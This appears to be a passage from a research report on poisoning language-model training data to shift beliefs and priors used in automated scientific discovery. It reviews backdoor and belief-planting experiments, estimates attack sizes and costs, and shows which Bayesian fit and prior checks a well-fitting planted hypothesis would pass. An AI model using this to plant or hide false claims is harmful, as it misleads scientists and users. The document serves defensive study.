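The dose experiments closest to contested scientific claims are in medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile by replacing 0.001% of its training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%, with no change in scores on standard language benchmarks.

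Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* quotes an estimate that an attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. The estimate is based on the assumption that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the corpus. At about 500 tokens per article, 40,000 articles are 0.001% of Llama 2's corpus, and the same rate implies 2,000 articles for a corpus of 100 billion tokens. If the required number is fixed, as it is for backdoors, those 2,000 articles would also be enough for Llama 2. For a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, the proportional assumption gives 400,000 articles, 200 times as many as the fixed one.

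No published experiment settles which is right for medical claims. The answer probably varies by claim, since a corpus contains far more about some conditions than others. Alber and colleagues report in their supplement how often each medical concept occurs in the Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of particular drugs are among the rarest. Researchers could use these counts to test directly whether misinformation about a rarely mentioned drug does more damage per token than misinformation about high blood pressure.

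The measurement is of limited use for priors because a rise in harmful answers does not show how far the model's odds moved between two competing medical hypotheses. Settled questions, on which most misinformation is plainly wrong, also differ from disputes in which experts support both sides.

### The size of the competing literature

These results fit together if planted text competes only with text about the same question. An idealised model that reproduces the frequencies in its corpus makes the idea precise. Suppose the corpus contains b documents backing a hypothesis and a documents backing its rival. The log prior odds are log(b/a). Someone who plants m more documents for the hypothesis causes a prior shift of

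log(1 + m/b)

A shift of 1 nat takes about 1.7 planted documents for every existing one that backs the hypothesis. The number of planted documents needed for a given shift does not depend on the size of the rival's literature. Overtaking the rival takes a − b planted documents, where a is the number of existing documents that back the rival and b is the number that back the hypothesis.

At the same starting odds, the number of planted documents needed to reach even odds grows in proportion to the size of the field. An attacker needs to plant 4,000 documents if 2,000 support the hypothesis and 6,000 support its rival, but only four if the numbers are 2 and 6.

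By the same reasoning, enlarging the corpus makes an attack harder only if the added text is relevant to the hypothesis. If a developer adds a trillion tokens of recipes and film reviews, a and b don't change, and the attacker needs no more planted documents than before. If the developer instead collects twice as many papers from the field, a and b double, and so does the number of planted documents needed. For a made-up trigger phrase, no clean document is relevant however large the corpus becomes, which would explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number needed was fixed. Comparisons between car makers are nearly as rare in ordinary text, which would explain why the effect on the base models in the table depended on the number of planted documents.

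This inference combines separate experiments, and real models depart from the formula in known ways. Souly and colleagues could not backdoor a model with 100 documents, although a few should be enough for a trigger with no competing text if only relative frequency mattered. A model evidently needs a minimum number of examples to learn an association. The same is probably true of beliefs, so four documents would be unlikely to change a real model's view of anything, even in an obscure field.

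The floor on the number of documents also limits what an attacker gains from a neglected topic. Suppose, for illustration, that no belief moves with fewer than 250 planted documents. An attacker would then need 250 documents to shift a dispute with 2 papers on one side and 6 on the other, the same number it takes to even out one with 100 and 350. The number needed would depend on the size of the literature only in disputes larger than about that second one.

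### Obscure and new hypotheses

Hypotheses with little existing text therefore look like the easiest targets. Graf and colleagues argue that planted text can saturate a language with few web pages more easily than English, so developers of models for those languages face a greater risk. A scientific subfield with a few dozen papers is in a similar position, even though its papers are in English. Bixonimania was the extreme case because the disease was invented and had no earlier literature.

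In *Layer of Truth*, however, the models' beliefs about common, concrete facts moved furthest towards the false answer, while those about specialised or time-specific facts were more stable, even though the models were exposed to all the facts equally often. If obscurity alone made a belief easy to change, those about specialised facts should have moved more.

Several explanations are possible. The models' confidence in common facts may have dropped more because it started higher. The false answers to easy questions, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal, are also familiar words that a model readily produces. More importantly, the researchers fixed the number of true and false statements for each fact, so specialised facts had as much competing text as common ones, whereas on the web they would have less. The experiment shows that a specialised subject is not easier to poison when the supply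 of opposing text is equal, but it does not test what happens when opposing text is scarce.

If obscure hypotheses are easy to target, the likelier reason is that a few planted documents can outnumber everything else written about them. *Layer of Truth* counts against the other explanation, that a model holds obscure beliefs so weakly that any pressure will change them.

For a new hypothesis, b is zero, so the formula gives an infinite shift for the first planted document. But a real model gives some probability to a claim it has never seen, based on related claims, much as the back-off rule does for a combination of operators missing from the corpus. The first documents about a new hypothesis might have a large effect, or almost none if the related documents in the corpus all make it look implausible. We cannot tell which from experiments with well-known facts and famous companies.

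At modest cost, model developers could measure how many planted documents shift a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several doses, to learn when poisoning works. To test beliefs in a similar way, a developer could invent proteins or minerals and write rival hypotheses about each one. It would give some hypotheses ten supporting documents and others a thousand, plant a known number in favour of the losing side, and record the log odds before and after instruction tuning. Because the subjects would be fictional, the test would affect no real scientific question, and the developer would have written every document on either side.

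## Whether a planted claim carries over into later reasoning

The dose experiments mostly asked models about the planted claim itself. A research program would seldom do that, and might instead have the model rank rival explanations, propose new ones or interpret a result, using prompts that never mention the claim. A model could repeat the planted claim when asked but not be influenced by it in this work, or it could answer correctly when asked and still lean towards the claim here.

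### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game to test whether a planted claim carries over into later reasoning. For each of some countries, they added 1,000 sentences about its capital to a model's training text. One copy of the model got false sentences, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matched copy got true ones in the same places, so any difference between the copies should come from the falsehoods and not from the extra training.

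A game board has eight city cards: the true capital, the planted false one and six others. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule, with no learned parts, then picks the card that best fits the answers. In four of the questions, the named cities include the true capital or the false one, but not both. The false card can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favor it, or two if a tie-break also favors it. Because the rule is fixed, the pick can change only if the model's answers change.

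Tian and Rizoiu also tested the same models directly by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the true and false capitals as the ending of a sentence. The table gives averages, in percent, over five training runs per model.

| Model | Prefers false capital in direct test | Picks false card, truthful training | Picks false card, false training | Picks true card, truthful training | Picks true card, false training |
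|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

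The poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but training on the false claim raised the share of boards on which the rule picked that capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

Poor play does not fully explain the gap between the direct test and the game. The smallest model plays poorly even after truthful training, but Qwen3.5-9B picks the true card 99.4% of the time after truthful training, and its poisoned copy still picks the false card on only 2.7% of boards. The error-correcting rule does not explain the gap either. On a single question that separates the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model leaned to the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthful copies. This shift is real but far short of the 100% in the direct test.

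A likelier reason is that the direct test, unlike the game questions, looks like the planted sentences. In the runs with the two smallest models, the training text also kept 465 true statements about each targeted country. The models had therefore seen both answers, and the form of the question may have determined which one they used.

Another test by Tian and Rizoiu supports this explanation. They asked poisoned models about a country's capital, for example which currency it uses. When the prompt requested only the currency, one model correctly gave the Chilean peso for Chile. When the prompt told it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models, the false city's details appeared in 63 answers when the prompt asked for the capital first and in one answer when it did not. Only four of the prompts passed the strictest checks,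 so the test shows that this can happen but not how often. A model that writes out its reasoning may use planted facts that it would not use in a quick answer.

False training also reduced correct picks more than it increased false ones. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy but picked the false card only 10.3 points more often. When some answers fit the true capital and others the false one, the rule can select a third card that no planted sentence supported. A planted hypothesis might likewise raise a different hypothesis in a ranking, which would make the cause hard to recognise.

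### Facts that pass the test

Tian and Rizoiu also tried 500 false statements per country, and the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). Someone checking these models with direct questions would have found no sign of poisoning in those 15 cases.

The decisions had changed anyway. In the smallest model, the poisoned copy chose the false card on 63 boards where its truthful twin chose the true one, and 26 of those boards involved facts that had passed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened on 18 boards, 12 of which involved facts that had passed. When Tian and Rizoiu compared two truthful copies, they found an average of only 3 such switches in the smallest model and 1.5 in the larger one.

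In the smallest model, the true capital's lead on the facts that passed was down to 0.15 nats per token. Almost any opposing evidence outweighs a prior that favours the truth by so little.

The result also depends on how answers are drawn from the model. If both capitals were single tokens, a lead of 0.15 nats would mean odds of only 1.16 to 1, so a program that sampled 30 answers would get the false capital nearly half the time, while one that took only the most probable answer would get only the true one.

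### Correcting the fact

A developer who finds planted falsehoods might try to correct the model by training it further on true statements. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B models trained on false statements in place of all the true ones. After 2,048 training steps on true statements, the models again preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But in the game they picked the true card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models that received the same correction scored 88.4%.

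The correction apparently damaged the poisoned models' ability to answer this kind of question, rather than leaving a false belief underneath a corrected answer. Before the correction, these models picked the true card on 81% to 94% of boards. Afterwards, they picked the planted capital on only 25 of 825. They answered "true" about equally often whether or not that was right, and did badly even on questions where it makes no difference which of the two cities is the capital. Only models with a history of false training lost the skill, but that finding comes from one model and three runs. In Llama and Gemma, clean models also lost it during correction, so the loss could not be attributed specifically to poisoning.

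A second version kept the true statements in the training text beside the false ones, which made it closer to a real corpus. After correction, both clean and poisoned models preferred the truth in 98.8% of comparisons, and the poisoned models' game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The poisoned models ended up better than the clean models in some runs and worse in others.

However, correction did not fully restore the size of the preference for the true capital. Its median lead in log probability was 4.5 to 5.1 in the corrected poisoned models and 12.9 to 16.8 in the corrected clean ones. Suppose a program used those leads as log prior odds and then received misleading data that favoured the false capital by 9.2 nats, as much as ten days of counting supplied in the detector example. The program would reject the true capital with the poisoned model and keep it with the clean one, even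 though both had passed the same test.

Ordinary further training did not help. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training the models on text that left out the targeted countries, they began their answers with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

### The arson arrests

Scientific hypotheses usually describe causes, which can't be tested with a list of capitals. A claim about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires is closer to such a hypothesis. Facebook posts in January 2020 said that police had arrested 183 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

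Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen model (the paper's main text and appendices give different versions) on 100 passages from the misleading posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Other copies got corrected versions of the posts or neutral text. Each copy then answered 12 prompts for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, and three runs gave 36 answers per condition.

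After false training, 15 of 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected training and 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that never mentioned arson. Only seven gave the figure 183, and the other eight gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for the planted number would have missed more than half of them. The models given corrected training were never trained on the false posts, so their result does not measure how well a poisoned model can be repaired.

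Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages said "arrests for arson", the models asserted arrests in 58.3% of answers if the passages gave the true count of 24, and in 66.7% if they gave 183. When the passages gave 183 but described charges, the models never asserted arrests. The models had learned the number separately from the relationship between the people and the fires.

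The falsely trained models also repeated the planted number less often as training continued, but their answers were still usually too high. When asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, they gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end. Tian and Rizoiu checked whether each reply exceeded thresholds of 50 and 100, both of which are above the true count of 24. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because many replies had moved to 133. Neutral training also ended with 68 wrong outcomes, so the false posts caused only part of the error.

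A model might similarly retain a planted scientific paper's proposed mechanism after losing the sample size and effect size. Asking the model for those figures would then fail to reveal the paper's influence.

### Beliefs implanted with invented documents

Safety researchers sometimes plant false beliefs in their own models, for example to overwrite dangerous knowledge. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic do this. A language model writes many documents that take a false claim for granted, and the researchers train the target model on them as if they were extra pretraining text. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with it, and they report success with all but the most implausible claims.

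Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's open assistant model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim they used 40,000 documents, including invented papers, news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The planted claims also affected the trained model's reasoning on tasks that didn't ask about them directly. One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. When asked to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, the model assumed that the ovens ran at the higher temperature. Telling the model that its recent training contained something false, and that it should answer from first principles, lowered its belief in the claims only slightly. When another model argued against a claim for four turns, the trained model often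 argued back with details from the invented documents.

Slocum and colleagues also had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to about 1,200 tokens and urged it to look for contradictions, but its answers hardly changed. It switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones might question themselves more effectively. However, larger models in the study held the planted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

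These results seem to conflict with the guessing game, where planted facts rarely changed decisions. The variety of the training text probably explains part of the difference. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had generated them. Variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but it had a much larger effect on whether they used the claim in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the same few sentence patterns, which is close to the low-variety end of that experiment. Planting papers, reviews and lecture notes that apply a hypothesis in different ways would therefore influence scientific reasoning more than planting many copies of one sentence.

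An outsider would have less power than Slocum and colleagues, who trained an already instruction-tuned model on about 20 million tokens per claim in a short run. Text planted in a pretraining corpus would have to survive instruction tuning, which removed most of the effect of planted comments in Graf and colleagues' larger models. Slocum and colleagues also used a language model to judge the answers and excluded ambiguous ones, so their rates may overstate how often a planted claim visibly shapes a reply.

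Document training can nonetheless carry over in models that a company intends to deploy. Anthropic reports that training Claude on synthetic documents illustrating its written principles is one of three steps that reduced misbehaviour in test scenarios unlike the training data. This result concerns conduct, and facts may not carry over in the same way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted a model's political opinions. The shift shrank with semantic distance from the original topics but still affected a separate test of gender bias.

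### Gravity and Roman concrete

The plausibility of a false claim matters a great deal. Slocum and colleagues divided their 24 claims into four groups. The most absurd group included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The "subtle" group included claims that sound reasonable to a non-specialist, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two groups were invented news events, one set before the model's training data ended and the other after.

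The model trained on the gravity claim used the planted inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find the error in a text stating the law, the model could identify the law as false. Subtle claims and invented news mostly went undetected in the same test.

Slocum and colleagues also tested ways to predict which claims would take hold. The untrained model's ratings of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were poor predictors. The probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions was a much better one, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. This matters for building priors, because a model's stated opinion can be a worse guide to its later behaviour than the probabilities it assigns.

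Plausible claims may just start closer to the threshold, rather than move further. If planted text adds 5 nats to the log odds of any claim, one that starts 3 nats behind its rival ends up ahead, and one that starts 15 nats behind stays far behind. Rival hypotheses in a live scientific dispute usually start close together, because specialists take both seriously.

Belief in the claims was about the same whether documents attributed them to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody, although rewriting technical passages in everyday language weakened it somewhat. Labelling every document as false at the top reduced belief only in the absurd claims. The models could recognise these documents as untrustworthy when asked about them, but training on them still instilled belief in the claims. The jokes that revealed the bixonimania hoax to careful readers might not have kept a model trained on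 the preprints from believing their claims.

### Ranking, proposing and explaining

Nobody appears to have run these tests on rival scientific hypotheses, so their bearing on priors can only be inferred. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of Wang and colleagues' work, argues that language models have a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could look up. If so, a model may have no single prior for planted text to shift, and the relevant number is whichever one a program extracts from it.

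Programs like AutoDiscovery prompt a model to judge whether a hypothesis is true and enter the answers into a formula. Asking the model directly in the same wording therefore measures the prior itself, even if the model might ignore the planted claim elsewhere. The same question could greatly overstate the claim's effect on a program that ranks hypotheses by their consequences, as it did in the guessing game.

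A model can also write a false claim while scoring the true one higher. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on 128 false statements per country and collected 17 answers in which it asserted a false capital. In ten of them, the model gave the true capital the higher score. None of the three models they compared did the opposite, writing the true capital while scoring the false one higher. If scientific claims behaved the same way, a check that compared a model's scores for a hypothesis and its rival could pass a model that then proposed the wrong one.

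A planted claim can also distort a model's proposals by coming up too often. After training on invented documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model sometimes mentioned the drug when asked how American regulators evaluate treatments for rare neurological diseases in general. A program that estimates priors by counting how often a model proposes each hypothesis would then assign the planted one a higher prior, whether or not the model would call it true. Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing ordinary web text into the training data, and a real corpus would dilute planted documents much further.

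The closest published case of a planted theory guiding research is an example from Slocum and colleagues about financial markets. They trained a model on invented documents in which a Dr. Elena Marconi had shown that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, then asked it to improve a trading algorithm. The prompt mentioned that traders seemed to cluster around certain percentage levels, but did not mention Fibonacci or Marconi. The model proposed building the invented theory into the algorithm and cited Marconi's 2018 research as its foundation. A model without this training might also have suggested Fibonacci levels, since some real traders watch them, but the trained model could have learned of Marconi and her theory only from the invented documents.

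Evidence in the prompt can still override a planted claim. When Tian and Rizoiu gave models trained on false bushfire posts the correct distinction between arrests, charges and other legal action, none of the models' 12 answers asserted arson arrests. But the prompt had to address the exact point on which the posts were wrong, and a scientist comparing two open hypotheses has no such information to supply.

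## Why a good fit to the data does not reveal a shifted prior

A scientist comparing two open hypotheses could detect a planted one from the measurements if it predicted them much worse than its rival. If the two predict the measurements about equally well, the fit gives no sign that anything is wrong.

### A constant in the log odds

Write s for the prior shift towards the planted hypothesis, in nats. The log form of Bayes's rule becomes

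log posterior odds = log prior odds + s + log Bayes factor

Shifting the prior does not change the Bayes factor, because each of its terms, P(D | H), takes the hypothesis as given and so does not include the weight P(H). It also does not change the best-fitting values of a hypothesis's unknown constants, the error bars on those values, or the residuals (the gaps between the measurements and the predictions). A plot of the fitted curve through the data would therefore look identical under a clean prior and a tampered one. The shift changes only how much weight the scientist gives that curve relative to its rivals.

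Suppose two hypotheses start at even odds and the data support them equally. Without tampering, each has a posterior probability of 50%. A shift of 3 nats toward the planted hypothesis multiplies its odds by 20, which raises its posterior probability to 95%. The table extends this to data that count against the planted hypothesis, again starting from even odds.

| Bayes factor against the planted hypothesis | Posterior with no shift | After 1 nat | After 3 nats | After 5 nats |
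|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 21% | 67% | 94% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 17% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |

A Bayes factor of 100 is strong evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale. With an unshifted prior, it would leave the planted hypothesis at a probability of 1%, and a 3-nat shift in the prior raises that to about 17%. Few scientists would accept a hypothesis at 17%, but an automated program might keep testing one it would otherwise have dropped.

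The argument has one exception, because the evidence for a hypothesis also depends on the prior over its unknown constants, and planted text could shift that prior too. Bartlett and colleagues note that changing the bounds of a uniform prior on the constants can reorder a list of equations while leaving the posteriors unchanged. In the detector example, theory C spread the daily average evenly over 0 to 10. For a count of 3, widening that range to 0 to 100 would cut the theory's evidence from 0.099 to 0.010, a loss of 2.3 nats, without changing its best fit. Planted text could not do this where the prior on constants does not come from text, as in Yuh and colleagues' program.

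### How long the data take to overrule a shift

If the planted hypothesis is false and fits even slightly worse than a true rival, enough data will overrule it. Each observation adds, on average, some number of nats in favour of the truth. The number of observations needed to cancel a shift is roughly

shift ÷ average log-likelihood advantage per observation

With an advantage of 0.01 nats each, a 3-nat shift takes about 300 observations to cancel.

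The detector example shows how much this varies. When the true average is 3 particles a day, theory A (which predicts 3) gains 0.92 nats a day on theory B (which predicts 6), so four days of counting would more than cancel the shift. If a theory E predicts 3.1 a day, theory A gains only 0.0016 nats a day on it, and cancelling the same shift would take about five years.

After 300 observations that each provide 0.01 nats of evidence, a scientist with a tampered prior has only cancelled the shift and returned to even odds, while a colleague with a clean prior already favors the true hypothesis by 20 to 1. The tampered analysis stays 300 observations behind from then on, but this matters less as data accumulate. After 1,000 observations, the false hypothesis has a probability of about 0.005% under the clean prior and 0.09% under the tampered one, a difference that would not change what anyone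 does.

Real data fluctuate around these averages. When each observation adds a small, independent advantage, the variance of the total is about twice its mean. After 600 observations the data favour the truth by 6 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The scientist with the tampered prior would still prefer the false hypothesis about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for the colleague with the clean prior.

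If rival hypotheses predict the same data, the advantage per observation is zero and more data never removes the shift. Yuh and colleagues' two explanations of how a drug slows an enzyme, by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on (its substrate) or by attaching elsewhere, are a realistic example. In the textbook equations, both mechanisms fit measurements at a single substrate concentration equally well, whatever the drug dose, because adjusting the drug's binding constant makes their curves identical. Raising the substrate concentration would distinguish them, but repeating the same measurements would not. If both mechanisms were fitted to measurements at a substrate concentration equal to the enzyme's half-saturation constant, then at nine times that concentration, and at a drug dose that would halve the enzyme's apparent affinity under competition, the competitive mechanism predicts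 a reaction at 82% of its maximum speed and the other predicts 60%.

So the number of observations matters much less than whether they distinguish the rivals.

### When the prior influences which data arrive

The estimate of 300 observations assumes that the comparison includes the true hypothesis and that the experiments keep testing it against the planted one. When a language model supplies the candidates, tampering could make both assumptions less likely to hold.

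Planted text might keep the true hypothesis out of the pool of candidates, and Yuh and colleagues say that further observations do not by themselves add a missing equation. The feedback their program gives the language model partly remedies this. For instance, a steady curve in the residuals of a straight-line model might prompt the language model to suggest something nonlinear. But this helps only if the candidates fit visibly badly. A planted equation that fits well leaves no pattern in the residuals to prompt a further search.

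The choice of experiments could also delay the correction. Yuh and colleagues' program chooses experiments by the information they are expected to give about which family of equations is right and about the constants within each family. If the program's weights on the families came from poisoned text, it would miscalculate the first part. An experiment that settles which of two theories is true yields 0.69 nats of information at even odds. At 95 to 5, its expected yield is only about 0.2 nats, so an experiment that only sharpens the estimates of the favoured theory's constants may score higher.

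This lasts much longer when the shift is larger. For a theory with three unknown constants, the nth measurement of the same kind adds about 3/(2n) nats of information about them. The decisive experiment would outscore another routine one after about two measurements at even odds, about eight after a 3-nat shift, and about 3,000 after a 10-nat shift. A modest shift would delay the decisive experiment by a few measurements, and a large one could postpone it indefinitely. These figures come from a simplified calculation. Yuh and colleagues' program would avoid the problem, since its prior weights are equal.

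Some programs also limit how much the data can influence the choice of rule. The simpler of the two methods by Zhang, Lian and Li compares an old rule with its rewrite on one batch of observations at a time, without combining likelihoods across batches. With batches of ten and an advantage of 0.01 nats per observation, the data contribute about 0.1 nats to each comparison, however long the program runs. If planted text made the language model write the false rule 20 times as readily as the true one, more batches would not correct this bias. Obvious differences between rules would still affect the choice, since a single extra mistake in a batch lowers a rule's log-likelihood by 2.9 nats.

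### Checking the fit

The usual way to test a Bayesian model against its data is a posterior predictive check. The scientist fits the hypothesis, uses it to simulate many datasets, and sees whether the real one looks typical of them. If the real data have far more zeros than any simulated dataset, for instance, the hypothesis is missing something.

This check uses only one hypothesis's predictions, so that hypothesis's prior weight doesn't affect the result. It can catch a planted hypothesis that fits the data badly. If the detector counts 30 particles in ten days, theory B, which predicts 60, would produce a count that low about once in 70,000 tries, and a scientist who ran the check would reject B whatever prior the language model gave it. Theory E would pass. Over a year it predicts 1,132 particles, while a true average of 3 a day gives about 1,095, and the probability of a count that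 low under E is about 14%. The year's data favour A over E by only 0.6 nats, so a 3-nat shift in the prior towards E would leave E with a posterior probability of about 92%, compared with about 36% under a clean even prior.

A scientist can instead check the average prediction of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The shifted prior changes this average, but if every hypothesis with appreciable weight fits the data well, any weighted average of their predictions fits well too.

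### Checking the prior

Statisticians have also developed tests of the prior itself. In 1980 George Box proposed judging a model by its prior predictive distribution, which describes the data that the model and its prior together predict before any are observed. In 2006 Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov adapted the idea to test the prior separately. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) explains that they applied the check only to a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on the unknown quantity. For the detector, the total count is a sufficient statistic.

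*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) defines a prior–data conflict as a case where the data support values to which the prior gives little or no weight. The test has three steps:

1. Check the form of the model first, such as whether the daily counts scatter as a Poisson distribution says they should.
2. Work out how probable the prior makes each possible value of the summary.
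3. Add up the probabilities of all the values that are no more probable than the observed one. A small total indicates a conflict.

Suppose planted text has moved the prior from even odds to 95:5 in favour of B, and the detector counts 30 particles in ten days. The prior predicts a count of about 60, with a small second peak in probability around 30. Counts no more probable than 30 have a total probability of about 6.6%, with 4.7% from nearly all of the small peak and 1.9% from the outer tails of the main one. This is weak evidence of a problem and misses the conventional 5% threshold. The data favour A by 9.2 nats, so the posterior is about 500 to 1 for A despite the shift.

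More data would not make the warning much stronger. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) cites a proof that, as data accumulate, the total converges to a value determined by where the truth lies in the prior. With two theories, if the true one is the less probable, that value is its prior weight, here about 5%. A shift of 7 nats would lower it to 0.1%, which would be easy to notice. The test is therefore sensitive to large shifts towards theories that the data contradict, but in those cases the data also do most to correct the conclusion.

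For theory E the test finds nothing, because E and A predict nearly the same counts and the observed total is in the middle of the range expected under either prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) shows that under a uniform prior the test result is exactly 1, the most reassuring value possible. An even prior over hypotheses would give the same result. So a prior that spreads its weight widely passes easily, and such a prior can contain a planted hypothesis.

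Passing the test also does not rule out bias. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) points out that a diffuse prior can avoid any conflict with the data and still tilt the analysis. For example, on a count of 3, the test gives theory C 0.70 when its range is 0 to 10 and 0.97 when it is 0 to 100. The wider prior passes more comfortably, but it reduces C's support relative to its rivals by 2.3 nats.

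When the test does find a conflict, the cause could be innocent. A physicist who began at 20 to 1 for B after reading ten honest but mistaken papers would get the same 6.6%. Statisticians usually respond by replacing the prior with a weaker one or leaving it alone. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) points out that sometimes no response is needed because the data outweigh the prior. Either response is sensible for a scientist who wants the right answer about B, but neither would prompt anyone to examine the training corpus.

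A scientist might also watch the total evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. If the data are equally probable under the planted hypothesis and its rival, moving prior weight from one to the other does not change the total. If the data are 100 times less probable under the planted hypothesis, a 3-nat shift toward it from even odds lowers the log of the total by 2.2 nats. The scientist would need a clean prior for comparison to notice that drop, since chance alone moves the log probability of a year of detector counts by about 13 nats in a typical year.

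Total evidence is more worth watching when the attacker can design a prior after seeing the measurements. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) discusses priors chosen to do the most damage to a conclusion, and observes that these worst cases depend on the data and make the observed data very improbable. Such an attack might therefore produce unusually low total evidence. Someone who plants text months or years before a model is trained usually cannot tailor a prior to the data. They can favour a hypothesis in advance, but if that hypothesis turns out to fit well, favouring it does not make the data improbable.

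### Trying several priors

Sensitivity analysis is probably the most useful of the standard checks. The scientist repeats the calculation with different priors and reports how much the answer changes. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (2014) works through an example from risk assessment. It mixes the original prior with a second one, raises the second prior's share from 0 to 1, and tracks the estimated safe dose. It also computes how fast the estimate changes as the share first rises above 0.

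With two hypotheses, the prior shift needed to account for the whole preference equals the log posterior odds. A 2-nat shift towards the favoured hypothesis would be enough to explain a 2-nat preference, but a 12-nat preference would need a 12-nat shift, which is more than any of the planted-text experiments with usable units have produced from realistic amounts of text. Scientists who report the Bayes factor next to the posterior let readers make this judgement with their own priors.

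Sensitivity analysis shows that a conclusion depends on the prior, but it cannot show that anyone tampered with the prior. When the data support the competing hypotheses equally, the posterior equals the prior, whether the prior is clean or poisoned. Honest analyses of sparse data often depend heavily on the prior, as the work on cosmic inflation did.

A sensitivity analysis that compares three language models may miss the shift if their developers all trained on the same web archive, because the planted documents may have shifted all three priors in the same direction. A better comparison would include a prior that uses no corpus, such as Desmond's count of nodes and symbols. If the learned prior and the corpus-free one disagree by several nats about two hypotheses that fit equally well, the scientist at least knows that the preference for one hypothesis comes from the text. Usually the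 priors will disagree because the text contains real knowledge.

### A bound when part of the prior is arbitrary

It is possible to ask how bad things could get without knowing what an attacker did. The idea of replacing a single prior with a whole class of priors goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study the class

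prior = (1 − ε) × clean prior + ε × q

where ε is a small fraction and q is a "contamination". In the least restricted version, q can be any distribution whatever. They ask how far the posterior can range as q varies, a question that Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, traces to work by Peter Huber in 1973.

Bayes's rule gives the worst case directly. The attacker does best by putting all of the ε on the planted hypothesis. If that hypothesis had no clean prior of its own, its posterior is

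ε L* / (ε L* + (1 − ε) m)

Here L* is the evidence for the planted hypothesis, and m is the total evidence under the clean prior. Suppose the data have ruled out every clean hypothesis except one, which has prior p and fits as well as the planted one. Then m = p L*, the L* cancels, and the posterior of the planted hypothesis is ε / (ε + (1 − ε) p). The table gives some values of this posterior.

| Clean prior of the surviving rival | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
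|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 134,239 | 93% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

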